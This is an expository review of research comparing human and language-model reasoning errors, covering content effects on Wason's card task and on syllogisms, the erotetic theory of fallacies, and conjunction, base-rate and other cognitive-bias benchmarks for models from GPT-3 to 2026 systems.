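Lampinen and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of its first and second choices. On comparisons and syllogisms, models were more confident when they were right and less confident when a conclusion contradicted common beliefs. Content affected confidence even on the comparisons, where it had no clear effect on accuracy. Accuracy scores can therefore miss an effect of content that is too weak to change the answer.

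The models also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer. This held for comparisons and syllogisms after the researchers accounted for content and whether the answers were right, though the link for syllogisms was barely statistically significant. The card problems showed no such link. Some of the same problems were therefore hard for both people and models, but possibly for different reasons. A person may slow down to search for a counterexample, while these models answered without any extra steps.

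### Card selection

On the card problems, both people and models had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. People did no better than this overall. Those who answered within 80 seconds were right an estimated 8% of the time on arbitrary rules and 12% on realistic ones, compared with an estimated 16% and 38% for those who took longer. Offering an extra 50 pence for a correct answer did not clearly help.

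The larger models generally did better than people. All five models did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although the advantage was only borderline statistically significant for PaLM 2-M and Flan-PaLM 2. When the researchers used the answers' raw probabilities instead of the corrected ones, the largest PaLM 2 model got more than 75% right on every kind of rule.

People and models also made different mistakes. If the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the correct choice is D and 7. As in Wason's version, people tend to choose D and 3, the two cards the rule mentions. The analysis by Lampinen and colleagues implies that people who answered quickly made this kind of choice about 62% of the time on arbitrary rules, compared with about 21% for the largest PaLM 2 model. That model more often paired the F, which cannot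 break the rule, with one of the number cards, doing so about 37% of the time, compared with about 10% for people. This difference is less certain than the one in accuracy, because some models' errors looked more like people's when the researchers used plain probabilities.

Two further sets of rules help show which part of the content matters. The first set combined parts of different realistic rules into absurd ones, such as "if they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". Models did well above chance on these, and the PaLM 2 models did even better than on the original realistic rules. The second set contradicted expectations, for example by requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit when a parachute was among the cards. Models were generally close to chance on these. People did poorly on both sets. Familiar things seem to help the models even in a senseless rule, unless the rule clashes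 with what the models have learned about them.

Some psychologists think people succeed with realistic rules because they evolved an ability to reason about social exchange. Realistic rules also helped these models, although nobody built such an ability into them, so the advantage does not require it. People might still have the ability, and the models might have learned its effects from human writing.

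### Errors that don't depend on belief

People also make logical errors when they have no relevant beliefs. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) studied these errors in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, using terms with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers.

Each premise of a syllogism can take four forms and put its two terms in either order, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs of premises. A conclusion about the two terms the premises don't share follows from 27 of these pairs. For the other 37, the right answer is "nothing follows". The human data came from an earlier online experiment in which 139 people each saw every pair once and chose among eight conclusions and "nothing follows".

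Eisape and colleagues gave the same choices to four sizes of PaLM 2, none of them fine-tuned. They wrote 30 versions of each pair with different terms, told the models to think step by step, and sampled 30 short responses to each version. They counted the most frequent conclusion as the model's answer.

On the 27 pairs with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The two largest models were more accurate than people, but the largest was slightly less accurate than the second largest. The pairs that were hard for the models were also hard for people, but some pairs that were hard for people were easier for the models. For example, from "some B are A" and "no B are C" it follows that some A are not C. People were barely better than chance on this pair, while the two largest models did much better.

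Other human errors persisted:

- If the premises link A to B and then B to C, people prefer conclusions that go from A to C, even when the order makes no logical difference. All four models had the same preference, and it was somewhat stronger than people's.
- Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This is wrong, because an artist can be a chemist without being a baker. What does follow, assuming there are some bakers, is that some chemists are not artists. Only 3% of human answers said so. Models of every size did very badly on this form too, and accuracy could even fall as size increased.

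The artists problem is unusual because people agree on the wrong answer, whereas their wrong answers to most hard syllogisms vary a lot. Eisape and colleagues looked for problems where answers were consistent but wrong, and the three clearest cases in the human data also stood out in the models' data. The larger models matched this human pattern more closely.

A majority vote among fallible writers would produce roughly this result, because it removes scattered errors but keeps shared ones. Eisape and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also suggest that the computer code in PaLM 2's training data may have taught the models to reason better than most prose would have.

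People are reluctant to answer "nothing follows", but they sometimes do. The models hardly ever did, so they scored close to 0% on the 37 pairs of premises for which it was correct. A model that was right on 75% of the other 27 pairs and none of these 37 would score 32% overall. This answer was rare partly because of how the question was asked. When the researchers instead asked about each conclusion separately, and counted "nothing follows" if the model considered none of them valid, it gave that answer for a substantial share of the pairs.

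The resemblance to people also varied between model families. Meta's Llama 2 models had about the same average accuracy as people, but they did poorly on some easy syllogisms, such as "some A are B, all B are C", and well on some hard ones.

Eisape and colleagues used a computer simulation of a theory of human reasoning to compare strategies as well as answers. In this theory, people imagine a few individuals who fit the premises, read off a conclusion, and sometimes search for a counterexample. The researchers could vary how often the simulation searched. The larger PaLM 2 models' answers were more like those of simulations that searched often, even when only wrong answers were compared. For Llama 2, this link disappeared when the researchers excluded correct answers. Similar answers are indirect evidence of a similar strategy, since a network could produce them using a different one.

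### Conversion and atmosphere

Ando, Morishita and colleagues (2023) tested two older explanations of human errors in *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO*. In conversion, people read "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A". In the atmosphere effect, a conclusion seems right because its wording matches that of the premises, such as a conclusion with "some" that follows premises with "some".

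In a dataset of 375 problems derived from a Japanese test of human reasoning, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither. GPT-3.5 got 52% right overall in English, but 26% on problems where conversion leads to the wrong answer and 39% on problems where atmosphere does.

These scores are weaker evidence of the two human errors than they appear, because the correct answer to every one of these problems was "neither". GPT-3.5 was right on just 38% of all the problems with that answer. It did no worse than that on the atmosphere problems, so a general reluctance to answer "neither" would explain its score there. It did worse on the conversion problems, so the evidence for conversion is better. Ando and colleagues did not compare the models with people on the same items.

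### Everyday reasoning in newer models

These results describe models that are now several generations old. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared people with newer models, but on everyday cause and effect instead of formal logic. They wrote 433 short scenarios, each with a missing word or phrase and two ways to fill it in. In one scenario, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the options are that the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move anything.

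The 142 people in the main analysis were right 71% of the time. The study also covered 46 models, and the researchers could examine the internal workings of 42 of them. The most accurate of those 42, Google's gemma-4-31b, did about as well as people. Two of the other four, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, both from 2025, did much better, at 90% and 87%. The smaller gemma-4-12b was right only 61% of the time, but its answers were the best predictor of which questions people would find hard.

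So the model that best matched people was less accurate than they were. Very accurate models match less well because they make too few errors. A model that gets nine out of ten questions right can't share most of the errors of people who get seven out of ten. DeepSeek-R1 still showed some resemblance to people, in that it tended to write out longer reasoning for questions that more people got wrong.

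Details that shouldn't matter had large effects on people's answers. In one scenario, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% correctly chose colder. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% did. Changes like this affected gemma-4-12b even more than they affected people. People in a second group who saw a question again often gave the same wrong answer and wrote a justification for it, so the human errors weren't just lapses of attention.

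Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns. For evidence, they examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads responded more to irrelevant content, such as whether the object was a painting or a vase, and others more to the relation that determined the answer. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced a model's resemblance to people more than switching off the others did. It also reduced accuracy more, so some of the lost resemblance could come from the model working less well.

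The stew question also shows why it can be hard to call an answer wrong. People who read that someone turns on a stove may assume the stew is about to go on it, since that is the usual reason to mention a stove. The task asked for the most likely completion, which depends partly on why a writer would include a detail.

### Is it a mistake to let plausibility count?

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater offer a similar defense of the most famous error, the one people make in Wason's card task. In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994), they argue that people treat the cards as evidence about the world, not as an exercise in deduction. On their account, people want to know whether the rule holds or the two properties are unrelated, and they choose the cards that should be most informative.

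A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this can favor the "wrong" card. Suppose the rule is that anyone who eats a certain mushroom gets a rash. 10% of people eat the mushroom and 20% have a rash. At first, it seems equally likely that the rule always holds and that mushrooms and rashes are unrelated. This is one bit of uncertainty. Asking someone about the other property reduces it by these amounts on average:

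| Whom to ask | Matching card (rule: if D, then 3) | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who ate the mushroom | D | 0.61 bits |
| Someone with a rash | 3 | 0.15 bits |
| Someone without a rash | 7 | 0.05 bits |
| Someone who didn't eat the mushroom | F | 0.01 bits |

If the rule holds, half of the people with a rash ate the mushroom. If it doesn't, only 10% of them did, so asking them helps test the rule. Someone without a rash will probably say no either way, because few people eat the mushroom. The two most informative choices correspond to D and 3, the answer people usually give.

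The result depends on the properties being uncommon. If 60% of people ate the mushroom and 70% had a rash, asking someone without a rash would give 0.40 bits of information, and asking someone with a rash only 0.06. The logically correct choice would then also be the more informative of the two.

Jonathan Evans and David Over soon objected that the analysis used the wrong standard of rationality and could not explain some experimental results. Donald Laming argued that it made unjustified psychological assumptions and that a correct analysis of this kind would agree with logic. *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) answers these objections by showing that an equivalent measure meets the first one and by modifying the model to fit the experimental results.

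The analysis makes most sense when the cards are a sample from a larger population. If the rule is only about the four cards on the table, turning over the 3 can't show that the rule is false. The analysis also does little to justify the language models' choices. The models tested by Lampinen and colleagues chose the D and the 3 together less often than people did, and chose the F, the least informative card in the example, more often.

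In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that researchers are often too quick to see biases in people, and that the same is true of some biases they report in models. For example, he thinks it can be rational for background knowledge to influence reasoning with "if". But he accepts that framing effects in models are real and undesirable.

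Using background knowledge can be sensible. Suppose people are told that a match lights if someone strikes it, and that someone struck a wet match. Most would hesitate to conclude that it lit, even though the conclusion follows by textbook logic. In conversation, "if" usually allows for unstated exceptions, and a listener who ignored them would often be misled.

This defense is much weaker when a task tests form alone. For the syllogisms, Lampinen and colleagues told people and models to assume the premises were true and decide whether the conclusion followed. A valid argument with a false premise can have an unbelievable conclusion, so believability was irrelevant to the task. People and all five models still showed a content effect, so their answers departed from the standard they had been given.

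A user who asks a model to check whether a contract clause follows from two others needs to know whether it does, even if judging by plausibility is a good habit overall. People with limited time may do well to keep that habit although it sometimes fails, which may explain the error.

It is less clear that the models understood the instructions. Removing them made little difference in most of the tests, which suggests that the models either didn't grasp them or couldn't act on them. The errors that Eisape and colleagues found are harder to attribute to misunderstood instructions or to the plausibility of the conclusions. Their prompt asked for the conclusion that "necessarily follows", the models wrote out some reasoning before answering, and no common belief about artists, bakers and chemists makes it plausible that no artists are chemists.

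## Can a model learn human fallacies from examples of correct reasoning?

The erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions") suggests that training models on text with fewer errors might not reduce their own errors. According to the theory, people reach many of their right and wrong conclusions by the same procedure, so a network that learned the procedure from good examples would make the mistakes too, even if it had none to copy. The evidence is indirect, because the two main studies of the idea tested models that were already trained and didn't train any on error-free text.

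### Premises as questions and answers

In *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning*, Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013) propose that people treat a premise containing "or" as a question about which alternative is true. On this theory, people take the next premise as the strongest possible answer, keep the alternative that fits it best, and drop the others.

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, illustrate this with a hand of cards. The hand contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. It also contains an ace. What follows? Most people say that there is a queen. On the erotetic theory, they get there like this:

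1. The first premise sets up two alternatives, "ace and queen" and "king and jack".
2. The second premise, "ace", has one card in common with the first alternative and none with the second.
3. People keep the alternative with the most in common and drop the other.
4. The remaining alternative includes a queen, so they conclude that there is one.

But the hand could be an ace, a king and a jack, with no queen. The king and jack make the first premise true, and the ace makes the second true. Step 3 is the mistake, because an ace doesn't rule out a king and a jack.

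The same steps give the right answer for modus ponens. "If there is an ace, there is a king" sets up two alternatives, "ace and king" and "no ace". When people learn that there is an ace, they keep the first and conclude that there is a king. Dropping the second is valid this time because it contradicts what they have just learned.

Modus tollens takes more work. "There is no king" matches neither alternative, so people keep both and add "no king" to each. To conclude that there is no ace, they must then notice that "ace, king and no king" is impossible. Koralus and Mascarenhas treat this check as optional, which would explain why people find modus tollens harder than modus ponens.

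Koralus and his collaborators later extended the theory to probability and choice. For example, people told that a woman is a math genius who loves outdoor sports may judge it more likely that she is a computer scientist and a climber than that she is a climber. According to the theory, they do so because the description fits the combined alternative better, just as the ace fits "ace and queen" better.

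### How another question blocks the fallacy

Suppose that before using the second premise, someone asks whether each alternative includes an ace. "King and jack" then splits in two, depending on whether there is also an ace:

| | Alternatives | Those that fit "there is an ace" | Must there be a queen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the question | ace and queen; king and jack | ace and queen | Yes (wrong) |
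| With the question | ace and queen; king, jack and ace; king, jack and no ace | ace and queen; king, jack and ace | No (right) |

Asking more questions doesn't change the conclusion of modus ponens. If someone also asks about the king, "no ace" splits into "king but no ace" and "neither", but learning that there is an ace still leaves only "ace and king". Koralus and Wang-Maścianica say a conclusion is in erotetic equilibrium if no further question would change it.

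Koralus and Mascarenhas proved that people will draw only valid conclusions if they ask about every basic statement in the premises before using those premises. This takes a lot of effort because there are many possibilities to keep in mind. In the example, asking about all four cards leaves seven possible combinations that fit the first premise, and Koralus and Mascarenhas put the limit of what people can keep in mind at five to seven.

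### How well does the theory describe people?

In *Illusory inferences*, Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015) gave 120 people four problems of this kind online. Between 90% and 94% drew the fallacious conclusion on each problem. On similar problems where the second premise was that a card was missing, only 13% to 14% drew any invalid conclusion, so the errors were not just carelessness.

The theory also predicts that the order of the premises matters, since people can't treat something as an answer before they have the question. When a second group saw the same premises in reverse, the rate fell slightly, to between 81% and 84%. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that those who still made the error went back and took the premises in the other order. They argue that the main rival theory, in which people match new information to mental models of a few possibilities, explains the basic fallacy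 but not the effect of order.

The fallacy also occurs in problems that don't involve cards. When told that every boy or every girl is coming to a party, and that John is coming, about 82% of people accepted that Bill is coming. That doesn't follow, because the guests could be all of the girls and John.

It is less certain that people are reasoning badly. *Reasoning with linguistic alternatives under cognitive load* contrasts the erotetic theory with accounts in which people read more into the premises than the words mean. If people take "a king and a jack" to mean that there is no ace, the queen does follow. Reading "or" as "one or the other but not both" isn't enough, because a hand with an ace, a king and a jack but no queen also fits that reading. The words "at least" in the first card example discourage the richer reading. Mascarenhas and Koralus's problems did not include those words,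 although the instructions said that the hand was large.

### Learning a shortcut from its successes

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argue that a network trained to approximate common sense should pick up the usual fallacies even if correct reasoning is vastly overrepresented in its training text. For example, a passage might say that either Ana drove and took the dog, or Ben cycled and took the camera, and then that Ana drove, so the dog is with her. In everyday life, usually only one of the two trips happened, so the conclusion is true. After training on many such passages, a network might learn to keep whichever alternative best matches the new fact, even if doing so never led to a false conclusion in the training text.

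Removing fallacies from the training text should reduce a model's fallacies if the model learned them by copying. If it instead learned a shortcut that usually works, the text also has to include cases where the shortcut fails and the writer avoids it.

However, a network trained on correct reasoning need not learn the shortcut, because valid logic fits the examples at least as well. The argument must also assume that text seldom contains cases that distinguish the shortcut from valid logic, and that the shortcut is easier for a network to learn. Both assumptions are plausible. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training a network only on sound inferences and then giving it the card problem. The Oxford researchers instead tested commercial and openly available models, whose training text very probably also included people committing these fallacies, so their results can't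 distinguish this explanation from copying.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In March 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gave three OpenAI models 61 problems in logic, probability and choice, based on the main examples in Koralus's book about the theory. The problems included versions of Wason's cards and the Linda problem. For each problem, the researchers asked what, if anything, followed, and separately asked whether the conclusion predicted by the theory followed. They adapted the wording for probability and choice. They counted an answer as a fallacy if it was wrong in the way the theory predicts.

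| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced the fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Endorsed the fallacy | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Produced a correct answer | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Endorsed a correct answer | 48% | 52% | 72% |

GPT-4 produced the fallacy on about ten more problems than GPT-3, and nearly all of this increase came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The rate at which models endorsed fallacies barely changed. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers than GPT-3, though this increase was statistically significant only when the model judged a conclusion.

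The shares of fallacies and correct answers could both rise because other errors nearly disappeared. When the models had to produce a conclusion, 26% of GPT-3's answers were errors the theory did not predict, compared with 2% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 may have learned to reason more like people, including when people go wrong. Or it may have stopped making miscellaneous mistakes and given the fallacious answer to problems that GPT-3 got wrong in other ways.

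The scoring also favored GPT-3. The researchers accepted a correct answer anywhere in a reply, even if the justification was nonsensical, as it often was. Many of the 61 problems came from experiments on people, but others were extrapolations from the theory.

The theory suggests that asking more questions could help prevent these fallacies. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tried two prompts on some of the problems where the models had committed fallacies. In one, they told the model to reason step by step. In the other, they told it to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives.

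| | Step by step | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4 of 8 fallacies blocked | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 19 | 7 of 19 |

The questions helped GPT-3.5 a lot but gave the other two no advantage over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Some of the fallacies might have gone away without either prompt, because these models can answer the same question differently on a second try.

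### A larger test with 38 models

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, generated 383 new problems with a program that calculates the theory's predictions. The program randomly altered and combined premises, and kept problems for which the theory predicted a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers then gave the problems unfamiliar themes to avoid material the models might have memorized. In one, an alchemist knows that cosmic dust is transmuting and vital mercury is time-bending, or that cosmic dust is immortality-granting and vital mercury is spirit-affecting. Given that cosmic dust is immortality-granting, it is tempting but invalid to conclude that vital mercury is spirit-affecting.

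Each model had to state what followed from the premises, and the prompt included a warning that nothing might follow. A language model translated each reply into formal notation without seeing the premises. Software then checked whether the conclusion was valid and whether the theory predicted it. The researchers measured general capability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one.

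The more capable a model was, the larger the share of its wrong answers that tended to match the theory's predictions. The rank correlation was a modest 0.36 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings), so capability accounts for about 13% of the variation in rank. Correlations with two other measures of capability, each available for only some of the models, were also positive.

A larger share of errors is not the same as a larger number of errors, as these made-up results show:

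| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 20 |
| Predicted fallacies | 15 | 10 |
| Fallacies as a share of wrong answers | 25% | 50% |

The stronger model's errors are twice as likely to resemble human errors, but it commits a third fewer fallacies. Having fewer fallacies would matter more to someone relying on the model.

The 38 real models did not improve like this. They were right 41% of the time on average, and capability had no detectable correlation with accuracy or with the number of predicted fallacies. So the study shows that human-like fallacies make up a larger share of better models' errors, not that better models commit more of them.

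The lack of improvement is surprising, but the test had some unusual features. It used only problems on which the theory predicted a fallacy. Answering that nothing definite followed apparently counted as correct, so a weak model could do well by being cautious. The sample prompts told models to answer immediately, and the few reasoning models were limited in how much they could think. The models dated from early 2025 or before, with GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the strongest, so the results may not apply to current models.

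Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises. By my count of their published significance tests, the change reliably reduced fallacies in 27 of the 38 models.

Depending on the model, 20% to 88% of the fallacies became correct answers. People's fallacies on the card problems also fell, but only by about a tenth, so the effect may be considerably stronger in models.

The comparison with people is loose because Richardson and colleagues report no human answers to any of the 383 problems. "Human-like" here means that an answer matches the theory's prediction, and the evidence for the theory comes mostly from simpler problems. In one generated problem, the first premise is that a certain moon is either visible or not visible to the naked eye, and the second is that either an asteroid or that moon is visible. The theory predicts that people will conclude that the moon is visible,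 as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. They might, but the first premise gives no information and might just puzzle them.

Richardson and colleagues, who presented the study at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, describe the main finding as a correlation and make no claim about its cause. They mention that stronger models may have trained on more examples of fallacious human reasoning, or that later training on human ratings may have made models reason more alike. Neither explanation requires a model to have learned its fallacies from correct examples.

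### Comparing errors with those of real people

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared newer models with people on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Because these puzzles require finding a rule from examples rather than drawing a deductive conclusion, they don't test the erotetic theory, but they do help show whether errors become more human-like as models improve.

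The researchers started with a program that solved each puzzle correctly. They had a language model propose small edits and kept the edited programs that reproduced a particular wrong answer, allowing a couple of mismatched cells in larger grids. This worked for about half of the human errors and a slightly larger share of the models' errors. In one puzzle, the rule was to color the odd shape out red and the others blue. A common human error matched a program that colored the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

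LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using features of these programs. Guessing would correctly tell a human error from a model error on the same puzzle 50% of the time. The classifiers did so 68% to 77% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium reasoning effort, where it was less accurate than people. For the same model at high effort and for Qwen3.5-27B, both more accurate than people, the classifiers were right 57% to 63% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

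So the weaker configurations' errors were easier to tell from human ones. Since three of the four configurations were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, differences in training text can't explain the whole pattern. But other measures give a less consistent picture:

| | People | GPT-OSS, low effort | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 60% | 25% | 51% | 72% | 81% |
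| How much simpler the mistaken rule was | 14% | 29% | 23% | 19% | 12% |
| Errors from using the wrong feature | 45% | 43% | 49% | 62% | 64% |

The second row shows how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were, after correcting for the method's tendency to shorten programs. On this measure, the stronger configurations were closer to people. The last row counts errors like coloring the rightmost shape instead of the odd one out, and the weaker configurations were closer to people on those. The human and model figures don't cover exactly the same puzzles, so small differences mean little.

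People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. Across puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and each configuration's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between configurations. The classifiers compared errors only on the 56 puzzles that people and every configuration sometimes got wrong. A model's mistakes on those puzzles can therefore look human even if, overall, it tends to fail on quite different puzzles than people do.

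## Do models share human biases in probability and choice, or repeat famous experiments?

Early language models made typical human errors on several classic puzzles about probability and choice. The strongest models of late 2026 mostly avoid these errors when the right answer can be calculated, but describing the same risk in a different way can still change the advice that recent models give. These results are hard to interpret because the puzzles are among the most widely discussed in psychology. A model trained on text about them might repeat either the published solution or the wrong answers people gave.

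### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 the Linda problem, and it made the usual human error. They also asked it whether a large or a small hospital has more days when over 60% of the babies born are boys. The small one does, because small samples vary more, but GPT-3 rated the two about equal, as people tend to. On a problem about taxis, where people often ignore base rates, GPT-3 came close to the right answer.

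*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 did worse than people on one conjunction problem. GPT-3.5 rated a woman as more likely to be an artist who likes to read than to be an artist in 18 of 20 trials, and 10 of 20 people made the same mistake. The ten people who answered correctly all saw that the longer description could not be more probable. GPT-3.5 chose "artist" once, and its explanation did not give this reason.

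The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hagendorff and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, found that such errors became more common as models grew, up to GPT-3, and then largely vanished in ChatGPT. The rise makes sense because a model has to understand a question fairly well before it can fall for the tempting answer.

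ChatGPT usually worked through the problems in steps, but it still got most of them right when the researchers prevented this. They thought its training had probably included enough similar problems for it to answer without working through them. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) reported that GPT-4 also avoided the errors.

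In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) found that models often made errors unlike those people make, and that the same model could give inconsistent answers to the same problem.

### Measuring a bias with paired prompts

A single wrong answer does not show what caused it, so many tests give a model two versions of a question that differ only in the detail that should trigger the bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests 30 biases this way. In its anchoring test, the control version asks a marketing manager only what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%.

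The score compares how far each answer lies from a reference point:

score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ is the answer to the control version, a₂ is the answer to the treatment version, and y₁ and y₂ are the reference points. The researchers set k to 1 or −1 so that a positive score means the answer shifted in the direction seen in people. Scores run from −1 to 1.

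Suppose a model allocates 40% in the control version and 60% after the question about 87%. If the anchor is the reference point, the distances are 47 and 27, and the score is (47 − 27)/47 = 0.43. If the model had instead allocated 20% after the question, the distances would be 47 and 67, and the score would be (47 − 67)/67 = −0.30.

Because the formula divides by the larger distance, shifts of different sizes can get the same score. A model that moves from 10 percentage points away to exactly the reference point scores 1, as does one that moves there from 70 points away. *CogBias* tested three models on items from this benchmark and found average shifts of only about 3 to 8 points, although shifts in opposite directions may have partly canceled out.

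Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, for 30 biases. They combined each bias with 200 management scenarios and made five versions of each combination, for 30,000 tests. GPT-4o filled in the details, and a manual check of 300 tests found flaws in three. The models could reason before choosing an answer. Each bias appeared in at least some of the models. The average score was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring, and 0.33 for both loss aversion and hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable once one knows it.

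The models showed two human biases strongly in reverse. People tend to prefer the current state of affairs (status quo bias), and investors tend to sell what has gained value and hold on to what has lost it (the disposition effect). The models favored change in both cases.

The sign of the score matters more than its size. A program that picked answers at random averaged zero on every bias, as expected. But when the researchers ignored the signs, it averaged 0.54, higher than any of the models, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.41. Measuring only the size of the changes can therefore make inconsistent answers look like strong bias. The smallest model seemed unusually unbiased, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

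No people took this test, so a positive score shows that a model is biased in the same direction as people, but not whether its bias is as strong. Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's bias and its size or general capability. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses the scores from Malberg and colleagues to study at what stage of training such biases arise.

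### Conjunction errors in newer models

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares the model with people unusually closely. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, an earlier study had asked Americans how likely Trump or Biden was to win particular states and combinations of states. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same 78 questions 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one of the participants. To imitate limited memory, they let it see only its last seven questions and answers.

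| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated likelier than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors where it was rated likelier than both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" rated less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average gap between 100% and the sum of the two candidates' chances in a state | 25 points | under 0.01 points |

GPT-5 was much more coherent than people, probably in good part because it answered more consistently. People made 78 quick judgments on a slider, and plain inconsistency probably explains a good part of their 58.5% error rate. Someone who typed random numbers for A, B and "A and B" would break the conjunction rule two-thirds of the time, because "A and B" would get the lowest number only a third of the time. Half of those errors would put "A and B" above both of its parts. The 58.5% can't be compared with the 85% who chose the feminist bank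 teller, because that problem included a description designed to mislead.

GPT-5's training data covered the election, although the prompt instructed it to answer as if the result were unknown. It gave Trump better odds than Biden in Georgia, which Biden won, so it was not simply reporting the result. The personas are a bigger complication because the prompt instructed GPT-5 to play an ordinary person giving a first impression. Some of the 18.8% may therefore be imitation of human error, and the study did not test GPT-5 without personas.

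Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models on 20 newly written character sketches, without personas. One describes Tomasz, who hikes every weekend with a camera and a field guide and keeps a list of the birds he has seen. The models estimated how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck for a living, and how likely he is to both drive a truck and belong to a birdwatching club. They saw the statements either in separate conversations or together. The table shows how many percentage points higher, on average, the models rated the conjunction than its unlikely part. A positive number is a conjunction error.

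| Model | Asked separately | Asked together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | −2.8 |

On average, the three commercial models made no clear conjunction error in either condition, though an average can hide errors on individual sketches. The other two models, which are openly available, made the error only when they were not shown both statements. Most of the undergraduates who tried the Linda problem made it even with both statements in front of them.

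### Base rates

Jhang's base-rate problems use tests with known error rates. Suppose that 1% of a group has some condition, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, someone who tests positive has the condition with probability

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3%

The correct answer is 50% if the base rate is 10%, and 79% if it is 30%. Someone who neglected base rates would give roughly the same answer in both cases. All six configurations in the table above did so well on a trial set that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for this bias. Their answers on the main set were also close to correct.

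The calculation was harder for some models when the numbers were in a story. On the ordinary 0-to-100 scale, four models with their built-in reasoning switched off were wrong by 6 to 33 points on average, while the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was wrong by 0.3. Qwen3-8B had the largest errors, and 14 of its 32 answers nearly matched one of the percentages in the story. It may have been copying numbers instead of combining them, but Jhang notes that a match can have other causes.

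Base rates are more contentious when they concern groups of people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated a set of 2019 experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and one of them has recently performed surgery. The task is to judge who the doctor is. People and models both gave answers close to what Bayes' rule implied from their own estimates of the base rates and of how often doctors and nurses perform surgery.

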